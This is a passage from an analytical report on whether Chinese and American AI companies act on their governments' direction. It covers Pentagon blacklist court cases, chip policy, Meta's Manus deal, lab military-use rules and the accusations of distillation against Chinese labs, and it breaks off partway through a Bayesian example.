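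The tender could look the same if DeepSeek's engineers had spent months helping the defence company. That possibility should be taken seriously because DeepSeek allegedly provides services to PLA research institutions and the Chinese government has the power to demand its help. Neither applied to Meta. But showing that DeepSeek cooperated requires evidence that it did something for the PLA in particular, and publishing a model for the whole world doesn't meet that standard. Such evidence could be a contract with DeepSeek as the supplier, a private version of a model, or its engineers' work on a military system.

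### What a sale proves

A company that voluntarily sells to a military shows that it is willing to do military work, and the sale disproves any claim that it has no military business. Depending on the terms, the sale may also give officials regular contact with the company's staff and some knowledge of its plans.

Supplying the military is weak evidence that the government directs a company. AI labs also sell most of their Pentagon products to banks and software firms, and would have developed them anyway. Products made specially for the military are better evidence. Anthropic, for example, developed its Claude Gov models for national security customers, so the government's needs have influenced at least part of its product range. This does not show that they influenced Anthropic's main research, which also has to serve a much larger commercial market.

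For China, the most useful missing figure is the share of each developer's revenue that comes from the PLA and the defence industry, including sales through subsidiaries and resellers. JOUAV and PIESAT, a satellite-data company that also won PLA contracts, are listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, so a researcher could begin with their published accounts. DeepSeek is privately owned and publishes much less. Outsiders would probably need its invoices, support records or testimony from employees to establish whether it supplies the PLA directly.

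The Pentagon could settle most of the questions about money on the American side by publishing the amendments to the July 2025 awards, the prices of the 2026 agreements, and what contractors such as Palantir pay the labs for military use. The labs' accounts may not help much, because American accounting rules require public companies to disclose only customers that provide at least 10 percent of their revenue. The Pentagon would fall far below that level for Anthropic even if it had spent the full ceiling.

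Even complete sales figures would not show whether a military directs a lab's work. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the lab's development plans from before and after a military contract, and check whether the lab moved staff or computing power to work that its other customers had not asked for.

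## Ownership and affiliation as evidence, and the American court cases

The Pentagon can put a company on the 1260H list, its annual list of Chinese military companies, without showing that the company has ever sold anything to the PLA. A tie to certain parts of the Chinese state is enough, and since December 2024 the tie can be loose. Because the list comes from the Pentagon, readers may take a listing as proof that a company serves the Chinese military. Lawsuits by some of the companies have revealed part of the evidence behind the listings, and it is often thin.

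### Two routes onto the list

In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia traces the law's history. The original law, from the late 1990s, dealt mainly with companies the PLA owned or controlled. In 2004 Congress decided that this missed firms helping to modernise the PLA, and extended the law to companies linked to the PLA or to Chinese ministries. Section 1260H, which created the present list, followed in 2021.

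A listed company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and must qualify by one of two routes. The first is a tie to a Chinese state body. The body may own or control the company, the company may act as its agent, or the two may be "affiliated". The bodies include the PLA, the police, the intelligence services and three government offices:

- SASAC, which manages the central government's ownership of state enterprises
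- MIIT, the industry ministry, which also regulates telecoms and the internet
- SASTIND, the defence-industry administration, which coordinates research on weapons

The second route covers "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. A company can qualify by knowingly receiving state assistance through programmes that the military planning system started, by holding a military production licence, or by having its premises in a military-civil fusion zone. Affiliation with MIIT, SASAC, SASTIND or the PLA counts here too.

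Congress added "affiliated with" to the first route in December 2024 and defined it as being "in close formal or informal association". It did not say how close the association must be or what the two sides must do together. The test covers ownership separately, and acting as an agent is close to direction. Affiliation could mean a supply contract, a joint laboratory, or a tie that supports none of the four claims. The test does not include the state's power to compel the company, although that power is the strongest part of the American case.

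### The published reasons for Alibaba and Baidu

The June 2026 list names 188 companies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Pentagon released an earlier version, which also named Alibaba and Baidu, on 13 February and withdrew it the same day without explanation (Washington Examiner, *Government withdraws published annual list of companies with Chinese military ties*, 2026).

The 2024 amendment also requires the Pentagon to publish its reasons for each listing. The Pentagon usually gives them in a sentence or two in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*.

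| Company | Published reasons |
|---|---|
| AVIC, the state aircraft maker | "Directly owned and controlled by SASAC"; affiliated with SASAC and SASTIND |
| COSCO Shipping | SASAC owns and controls it; it "officially acts on behalf of the PLA"; state assistance; indirectly affiliated with SASTIND |
| JOUAV, a drone maker | Directly affiliated with MIIT and the PLA; state assistance; located in a fusion zone |
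| Tencent | "Indirectly affiliated with the PLA" |
| Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime | "Indirectly affiliated with SASAC"; fusion contributor "because it is affiliated with MIIT" |

An outsider could check the relationships cited for AVIC and COSCO Shipping. SASAC's ownership of AVIC is public, and if COSCO Shipping officially acts for the PLA, there should be orders or agreements showing it.

The reasons given for Alibaba and Baidu are much harder to assess, because the Pentagon does not say what the affiliation consists of. SASAC supervises state enterprises throughout the economy, including the three big telecoms operators, so a large cloud company could hardly avoid doing business with some of them. MIIT regulates every Chinese internet company. But the ministry also has a military side, which oversees SASTIND and the "Seven Sons" universities, and a joint project with that side would be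 a serious tie. The Pentagon's wording could describe either routine dealings or a military tie. It is also identical for Alibaba, Baidu and the facial-recognition company SenseTime, so it does not show how the three differ.

In its published reasons for listing Alibaba, the Pentagon does not mention the PLA or any of the November 2025 White House memo's allegations about customer data and software flaws. The Pentagon sends Congress a classified version of the list, so it may be keeping evidence for these claims secret. It may also have chosen the tie that was easiest to establish.

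### Xiaomi, DJI and Hesai

The smartphone maker Xiaomi won its case in 2021, under the older law. The Pentagon had listed it that January, when a listing barred Americans from investing in the company. Officials relied on Xiaomi's plans to invest in 5G and AI, and on an award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received for contributions to Chinese socialism. On 12 March Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing. He reasoned that hundreds of other business people had won the same award, and that 5G and AI were becoming ordinary features of consumer electronics. He also read "affiliated with" in the older law as requiring something close to common ownership or control. The Pentagon dropped the listing in May.

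Congress put the same phrase into Section 1260H in 2024 but defined it much more loosely than he had. The Pentagon no longer has to show common ownership, though an award might still fall short of a "close" association.

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, has been on the list since October 2022. On 14 August 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled on DJI's challenge and upheld the Pentagon's finding that the company receives state assistance (Garcia, 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*). China's main economic planning agency, which has links to the military command, had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and a news article said such centres enjoy tax breaks and cash subsidies. DJI's lawyers said the company had never received anything through the status, but the court held that the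 Pentagon could reasonably infer from the article that it had.

A status that 1,636 centres share is weak evidence that any one of them serves the military. DJI argued that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan also have the status and make products with military applications, yet the Pentagon had not listed them. The court rejected this argument because the Pentagon does not have to investigate every similar company before it lists one. But if DJI is right about the foreign carmakers, the status indicates a large manufacturer with a research department in China, and many such companies have nothing to do with the PLA.

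The Pentagon had also concluded that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but had blacked out all its reasons. The district judge upheld this conclusion anyway, using other parts of the public record. Garcia reversed that part of the ruling, because a court may judge an agency only by the reasons the agency gave. The district judge can now read the classified version and decide again. DJI might stay on the list even if it wins the whole case, because the Pentagon gave new reasons in June 2026 for listing it.

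Four days after the DJI ruling, the same court decided the case of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars. In October 2024 the Pentagon had cancelled Hesai's first listing and immediately listed it again on additional grounds, without showing the company the unclassified evidence or letting it respond. The Pentagon argued that warning companies would let them hide their ties to foreign governments. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, found that officials had not explained how this would apply to a publicly traded company that already knew they were watching it. The court held that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's right to due process.

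DJI had lost a similar complaint because its lawyers argued that the listing had largely shut it out of its business. That was hard to defend, since DJI is still the market leader. Hesai's lawyers instead argued that it had lost the right to compete for government contracts, a loss that follows automatically from a listing.

Hesai won on procedural grounds. The court did not examine the evidence, so the ruling does not settle whether the company has ties to the Chinese military. The court left the listing in place while the Pentagon follows the proper procedure. The ruling could make the list more reliable, because a company that sees the evidence in advance can point out mistakes.

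### The mistakes about WuXi AppTec

WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, met Pentagon officials in 2024 and 2025 to explain its business. On 8 June 2026 it wrote to dispute the reasons given in the withdrawn February list. Hours later the Pentagon published the new list, claiming in the same words as before that SASAC indirectly owned WuXi and that WuXi was indirectly affiliated with SASTIND and the PLA. WuXi saw the internal report behind those claims only after it sued.

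On 7 August Boasberg blocked the listing. The Pentagon's claim about ownership rested on a web post, which officials had read as showing that AVIC held 5.32 percent of WuXi through an investment fund. The post actually said that WuXi's shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund's portfolio. Boasberg called the Pentagon's conclusion "flat-out wrong". WuXi calculated that a 5.32 percent stake would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. WuXi said the fund had bought about $200,000 of shares on the open market, roughly 0.001 percent of the company.

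To tie WuXi to SASTIND, the Pentagon cited five sets of drug studies that it said WuXi had conducted in partnership with universities under SASTIND's supervision. All five came from a table of approvals issued by China's science ministry. The table lists four roles for each study, and WuXi or a subsidiary appears only as a "third-party laboratory". Most of the applicants were global drug makers, and the hospitals belonged to the universities. The table does not describe any agreement between WuXi and a university. WuXi's chief executive said that the applicant hires the hospital and the laboratory separately, and that WuXi tests the samples at its own sites without working with the hospital.

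The tie to the PLA rested on one more entry in the same table, for a study at the PLA General Hospital. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk had applied for the approval, and a WuXi subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia did not decide whether these ties, accurately described, could justify a listing, because a court cannot substitute its own reasons for the Pentagon's. Boasberg therefore left open whether a $200,000 holding counts as ownership and whether laboratory work could ever amount to a close association. On the first question, the district judge in DJI's case had read the law as requiring some control.

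He did doubt that a company can be "indirectly affiliated." The statute applies "directly or indirectly" to ownership and control, and grammatically the phrase probably does not extend to affiliation. If a later court agrees, the Pentagon would lose its only published reason for listing Tencent and one of its two reasons for listing Alibaba and Baidu.

Boasberg wrote that the listing officially brands WuXi "an instrument of the Chinese military", and the label has also hurt the company's business. WuXi earns about 70 percent of its revenue from American customers, and within weeks of the listing some of them had cancelled projects or started moving work to competitors. A supplier suspended shipments. These losses fit the first step of the argument that such labels can be self-fulfilling, which is that the company loses foreign customers. There is no sign that WuXi then turned to the Chinese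 state to replace them.

The Pentagon took WuXi off the list on 9 November but can list the company again if it finds better reasons, because the removal was "without prejudice to relisting" (Zhang, 2026, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*).

### Alibaba's suit

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in California on 23 June 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, the company argues that the Pentagon lacked adequate grounds for listing it and followed an unfair procedure, and that the law is unconstitutionally vague. Alibaba also challenges a separate law that stops the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also represent a Chinese company on the list.

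The lobbying law took effect at the end of June and made lobbyists choose between Chinese clients and American defence contractors. Fortune (2026) reported that all of Alibaba's lobbyists dropped the company. In July the government agreed not to enforce the law against Alibaba while Judge Eumi Lee considered the matter, and on 26 October she granted an injunction.

That ruling covers only the lobbying law. Alibaba can again hire lobbyists who also work for Pentagon contractors, but it remains on the list and is still challenging the listing (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Two subsidiaries of the carmaker BYD have brought a similar suit over lobbying. The government has until late December to appeal against Lee's ruling, and it is unclear whether it will.

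The listing also has more practical force than it did in early June. Since 30 June the Pentagon has been unable to sign new contracts with listed companies, and from 2027 it also cannot buy their products through third parties. A source told Baptista and Chen that listed Chinese technology firms fear the second rule would remove their products from American defence supply chains altogether, though the two reporters quote no company that has lost sales because of it.

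Apart from the doubt about indirect affiliation, Alibaba's case may depend on what "contributor" means. The Pentagon calls Alibaba a military-civil fusion contributor because of its affiliation with MIIT. The law may treat that affiliation as enough by itself, or it may require the Pentagon to show that Alibaba actually contributed to China's defence industry. The appeals court did not decide this question in DJI's case because both sides had accepted that the Pentagon needed to find a contribution.

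### What the rulings settle

A judge reviewing a listing asks whether the Pentagon followed the law and had enough evidence for the reasons it gave. The Pentagon needs only a small amount of evidence, enough that a reasonable person might accept it as adequate, even if the judge would have reached a different conclusion. Courts defer even more on national security, and Boasberg accepted that the Pentagon's view of the risks from military-civil fusion deserves considerable respect.

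In upholding the finding of state assistance, the court therefore found that the Pentagon could reasonably think DJI was receiving subsidies, not that DJI serves the PLA. WuXi's victory does not establish its independence from the Chinese state either, because Boasberg ruled on whether officials had read their sources correctly. Global Times presented WuXi's removal as a victory that exposed the lack of facts behind Washington's national security claims in general. One badly researched listing cannot show that, particularly when another company lost most of its arguments a week later.

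The cases are also a poor sample of the list, because a company is more likely to sue if it thinks the evidence against it is weak. AVIC, for example, would gain little by disputing in court that SASAC owns it. The errors about WuXi therefore do not mean that most of the 188 listings contain similar ones, though they show that nobody outside the Pentagon had checked the evidence before publication and that a listing could be published with a serious mistake.

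The government did not tell Boasberg of any classified intelligence about WuXi, so the public evidence was apparently all there was in that case. The most important reasons in DJI's case are secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether Alibaba's listing is more like WuXi's case or DJI's.

### The same test applied to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Boasberg tried the Pentagon's reasoning on an American institution. The University of Michigan appears in the same table of drug studies, as the applicant for one at a hospital affiliated with Peking University. It had a more direct role than WuXi, so by the Pentagon's logic, he wrote, "a member of the Big Ten" would be a Chinese military company. (The Big Ten is an American college sports league.)

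Replacing the Chinese bodies with the Pentagon in the same criteria would show which frontier labs would count as "American military companies". A company needs to meet only one criterion.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon owns or controls it | No | No | No |
| It is in "close formal or informal association" with the Pentagon | Yes | Yes | Yes in 2025; arguable since March 2026 |
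| It acts as the Pentagon's agent | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| It receives assistance through military programmes | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable for 2025 |

OpenAI and Google meet the second criterion easily, through their 2025 awards and their agreements to run models on classified networks.

In 2025 Anthropic qualified as clearly as the other two, and its top-secret clearance was roughly comparable to the military production licence that counts against a Chinese company. Its position is less clear now that the Pentagon has declared it a supply-chain risk. But the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model after that declaration. An official in Beijing who applied the American wording could therefore list Anthropic as an arm of the US military, even though the Pentagon was treating the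 company as a danger.

The assistance criterion is harder to apply. The Pentagon paid the labs to build prototypes, which is different from subsidizing them. But the labs' money came directly from the military, whereas the Pentagon inferred DJI's subsidies from a news article about a civilian planning agency.

Replacing every Chinese body with the Pentagon also makes the test harder to meet than the original. SASAC and MIIT are civilian bodies. A closer American equivalent of MIIT might be the Commerce Department, which controls exports of advanced chips. If an informal association with Commerce counted, an American AI company could qualify without ever dealing with the military.

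All three labs would have been on the list in 2025, and the test would not have distinguished the one that was about to refuse the Pentagon's terms from the other two. Affiliation is therefore nearly useless for telling which companies do what their government wants. Anyone who accepts an indirect tie to SASAC as proof that Alibaba serves the PLA should also accept that OpenAI serves the Pentagon, because OpenAI's ties to the military are closer and better documented.

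Ownership distinguishes companies better. None of the three labs would count as an arm of the state by that test, but the rare-earth miner MP Materials might, because the Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to buy a stake that would make it the company's largest shareholder. In China, AVIC and the electronics group CETC would both count. Still, ownership alone would miss most of the PLA's regular AI suppliers.

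American officials can fairly reply that the comparison ignores how much more dangerous it would be for a Chinese company to refuse its government than it was for Anthropic. But that difference comes from China's laws and courts, so it applies to every company in China. It cannot explain why the Pentagon listed Alibaba but not a rival with the same legal duties.

A broad test may still be a sensible precaution against Chinese state influence in the military's supply chain, although WuXi's lost customers suggest that mistaken listings can be costly.

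An analyst can learn more from the reason given for listing a company than from the listing itself. "Officially acts on behalf of the PLA" is a claim about conduct, and it matters a great deal if true. The Pentagon describes the drone maker JOUAV as "directly affiliated" with the PLA, which is vague, but CSET independently found that the company had won 12 PLA contracts. For Alibaba and Baidu, the analyst would need to know what the affiliation with MIIT involves, because a joint weapons project would be strong evidence of military work, while an ordinary telecoms licence would be no evidence of it.

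## Whether companies' conduct follows government aims or commercial ones

A tie to a ministry gives officials a way to influence a company, but it doesn't show that they use it. Analysts also have to look at what the company does, which is often ambiguous. In December 2026 Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent was considering moving as much as half. Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, so they may be doing what it wants. But a month earlier the US Commerce Department had made it harder for them to rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which gave them a commercial reason to find other suppliers whatever Beijing wanted.

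Cases where the government's wishes conflict with the company's commercial interest are more informative. If the company gives up money to do what officials want, they may be directing it, but if it chooses the money, they probably aren't, at least on that question. The test is imperfect because the people who run companies sometimes give up money for their own convictions.

### Chinese pressure to stop buying Nvidia's chips

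In July 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after blocking sales in April. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Reuters reported in August that they had summoned Tencent, ByteDance and others to explain their purchases, and in September that Alibaba and ByteDance still wanted the chips. The officials mostly prevailed. Nvidia sold only about $50 million in H20s in the quarter that ended in October, and its finance chief blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition for the missing orders.

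That September, the Financial Times reported a more direct instruction from China's internet regulator, which told companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands. This case is a weaker test than the H20 of whether companies were following the government, because Reuters had reported a day earlier that some large firms thought the chip was too expensive for what it could do.

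According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried, but could not complete a successful training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. The attempt reportedly delayed the model. DeepSeek's willingness to try is evidence that officials influenced it, but it dropped the effort when it failed, and there is no public sign that officials punished it.

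Companies' needs can also change the government's policy. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, for several large companies. The Information's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* reports that by September Chinese AI firms were short of computing power for their chatbots and agents, and that the government signalled that it might let some of them buy a new Nvidia chip for professional computers. The industry ministry had approached ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies about the chip, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026).

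This is good evidence that the Chinese government directs what AI companies buy, but much weaker evidence that it directs what they build. Industry executives expect Chinese chips to slow the development of models, so the policy works against the goal that American officials usually attribute to Beijing, which is to catch up with American AI as fast as possible. A company may therefore be able to serve only one of the state's two aims.

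### Travel limits on AI staff

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. In March The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company, was holding their passports.

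These limits can hurt a company that wants to recruit, raise money or find customers abroad. But they also make it harder for competitors to hire its staff, so a founder might welcome them. High-Flyer's role makes it especially hard to tell whose idea the DeepSeek restrictions were. The authorities seem to have prevailed where they gave instructions, although outsiders would learn only by chance about someone who quietly ignored the advice. The reports show control over where people can go, but not that officials told anyone what to work on.

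### Meta's purchase of Manus

In March 2025 Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent for tasks such as web research. The company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore after Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in it. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the move let the company avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms. In December Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion, roughly four times its earlier valuation.

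Chinese regulators began an investigation soon after the announcement. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that they had barred two of the founders from leaving China. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, then ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. Meta had said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Meta still followed the order, and by June it had cut its operational and data ties with the start-up (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*).

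In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again. It also said it would delete data that some users had created since the sale. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) attributes the deletion to unspecified "regulatory requirements".

The Chinese government got everything it wanted, even though the buyer was American and Manus had already left China. Moving abroad evidently does not put a Chinese-founded company beyond Beijing's reach, at least while its founders can be in China. The government stopped a sale, but no public evidence shows that it told Manus what to develop. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that the founders are back in control. American regulators made a Chinese company sell the dating app Grindr in 2020, also for security reasons, and that did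 not turn Grindr into an arm of the American state. The Manus case is much better evidence that Beijing can compel companies than that it directs their work.

### Why Chinese companies release open-weight models

Beijing has promoted open-source software for years, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for more support for open-source AI. Chinese companies have since released many of the world's best open-weight models. This does not by itself prove that the government ordered them to.

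The companies also had commercial reasons to release their models openly. DeepSeek has published its models since 2023, and Liang said in a 2024 interview that openness earned the company respect and attracted talented staff. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued that year that closed models would stay ahead. Baidu reversed its position in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's success, and released its Ernie 4.5 models openly that June. Pressure from a competitor explains this timing much better than the government's ambitions, which were much older. Beijing had launched a comprehensive AI plan five years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

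The models that companies have kept closed are better evidence of their motives than their open ones. Alibaba has released dozens of open-weight models but kept some of its most capable ones closed, including Qwen3-Max in September 2025, so that customers had to pay Alibaba to use them. ByteDance has also kept its flagship models closed. Both companies chose the more profitable option over the one the government would have preferred. There is no sign that Beijing objected, but it may not have cared enough to press them, so these cases do not show that companies would win a dispute over openness. Since companies evidently can choose whether to release a model openly, an open release is weak evidence of an official order.

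### American labs and their rules on military use

American labs lifted most of their own restrictions on military work before the Pentagon gave them large awards. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In June Anthropic made exceptions to its rules for selected government agencies, mainly to let them analyse foreign intelligence. Meta opened Llama to national security agencies that November, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

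No public record shows the Pentagon demanding any of these changes. It wanted commercial AI and the labs wanted customers, so their interests mostly aligned. The Pentagon later committed too little money to explain the decisions, but a lab may have hoped for larger contracts or for the goodwill of officials who regulate it. Google's leaders also gave a political reason, writing that democracies should lead the development of AI.

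The main commercial risk was losing staff. In 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. A similar protest over Project Maven in 2018 had led Google to change course, but the 2024 letter did not. The different outcome shows how much more willing Google had become to do military work, but it doesn't show that the government caused the change.

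This evidence suggests that the companies led the changes in 2024 and 2025. The government began to lead in January 2026, when Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts and most of the labs accepted broad terms. Chinese analysts who cite the earlier changes as proof of Pentagon direction would therefore have a stronger example in the events of 2026.

### American companies on both sides of export controls

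Nvidia's interests and Washington's policy conflicted openly in 2025. When the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the controls and met President Trump, and in July the government relented. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

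Some officials already thought that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so Huang was not the only cause of the policy change. But Nvidia spent much of the year trying to change a national security policy and largely succeeded, which makes it hard to describe the company as carrying out its government's aims. The government has since tightened some controls again, including those on renting chips abroad, so Nvidia's influence has limits.

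Anthropic lobbied the government to keep and strengthen a Biden administration rule that limited chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025. Export controls would help Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues that security requires them. OpenAI also had a commercial interest when it urged the government to attribute DeepSeek's conduct to Beijing, telling the White House in March 2025 that its competitor was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled".

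Nvidia and Anthropic were asking Washington for opposite things, so they could not both have been following its instructions. Each company was trying to influence government policy.

Another of Anthropic's decisions looks more like government direction, but the beliefs of the company's leaders explain it better. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. An analyst in Beijing would expect a state instrument to give up money for something that would please American security officials. But no law required the decision, and the administration was loosening restrictions on chip sales to China at the time. A decision that loses a company money and helps the government is strong evidence of direction only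 if the company's leaders did not already want to make it.

### From three laboratories to "China"

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It used IP addresses and other technical data to attribute this activity to the three labs, and traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a letter to the House China committee, according to Defense One (2026).

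Anthropic blamed the labs for the campaigns. It wrote that some foreign labs are "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party", but gave no evidence that the Party had ordered any of them. Most of the details suggest commercial competition. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of the exchanges, and redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek, which American officials most often describe as an arm of the state, accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, or less than 1 percent.

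A few of DeepSeek's requests suggest state influence. DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably to train its own chatbot to avoid these subjects. Chinese rules on political content would explain those requests, but not why DeepSeek also wanted Claude's help with reasoning.

Two months later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memo about distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes him blaming "foreign entities, principally based in China". He named no company, and his wording leaves open whether the Chinese government was involved.

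Some news organisations distinguished between companies and the state. AP (2026) described a crackdown on foreign technology companies. Others blamed China itself, among them Reuters (2026), the government-technology site MeriTalk, Axios in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) and the Washington Examiner in *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

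| Source | Who was responsible, in its words |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 23 February | "three AI laboratories" |
| White House memo, 23 April | "foreign entities, principally based in China" |
| AP on the memo | "foreign tech companies" |
| Reuters on the memo | The White House "accused China of stealing" |
| MeriTalk on the memo | Campaigns that "China has launched" |
| Washington Examiner on the memo | "China is conducting industrial-scale espionage" |

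English speakers often say "China" when they mean Chinese companies, as in "China makes most of the world's solar panels", and the journalists may have meant only that. But a reader who sees "China" next to "espionage" will probably think of the government. Several of these articles also quote Kratsios's more careful phrase after the opening, so readers who get that far could notice the difference.

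US officials and Anthropic both accused particular companies but warned about rival countries. On 24 April the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three labs, which it named, and to raise concerns about extraction by "adversaries", Tech Edition's *US escalates AI theft claims against Chinese developers* reports. In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about a larger campaign, in which it said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges. The company warned that distillation could speed up China's progress towards the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

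In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the original three labs and listed the American models that each had copied from. Their only claim about the government's role was that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly pointed out that this alleges awareness, not direction. The agencies also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but CyberScoop reported it as a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy", attributing the companies' strategy to the government.

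The American government was largely following the companies. Anthropic published its accusation two months before Kratsios wrote his memo, and in June it was still asking for protection that existing export controls did not provide, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. Researchers at Fudan University saw the memo as preparation for export controls and sanctions aimed at models and algorithms. They may be right about Washington's plans, but a Chinese analyst would be wrong to conclude that Washington had used Anthropic to make the case, because Anthropic made its accusation first.

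### How the labs and Beijing replied

The labs mostly denied the accusations or did not respond. The most specific exchange concerned the Kimi K3 model, which Moonshot released in mid-July 2026. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's corporate business, told reporters on 21 July that K3's improvement came from new architecture, not copying, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* ("Kimi K3 takes off, Moonshot responds to the controversy") (李, 2026). Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had criticised K3's release, also accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

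Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, joked that the company must have set a world record, since K3 came out only 15 days after Fable's release on 1 July. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the American start-up Snorkel AI, also thought it almost impossible to train so strong a model on Fable 5 so quickly, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But Anthropic had already offered Fable 5 before 12 June, when the Commerce Department restricted it, so Moonshot could have had some access earlier than Xia's dates suggest. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* confirms the 12 June date. The timing casts doubt on the claim that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but it does not rule out that Moonshot used some of Fable's outputs late in training.

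Beijing answered on behalf of both the companies and the country. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July the commerce ministry rejected the allegation against Moonshot and argued that labs in both countries use distillation (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). After the September advisory, it called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue" and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

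In its reply that day, however, the foreign ministry treated the American accusation against companies as an accusation against China. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited "China's AI development" to national self-reliance and that the ministry told Washington to stop smearing China. Such a response invites outsiders to make the error of perceived centralisation, but a government that defends its companies abroad has not necessarily told them what to do. The American government, for example, took up Anthropic's complaint during a court case against the company.

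### How far a piece of evidence should change an estimate

The advisory's word "awareness" raises a question of degree. Bayes' rule can answer it with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

In this invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the Chinese government directed the release of an open-weight model.

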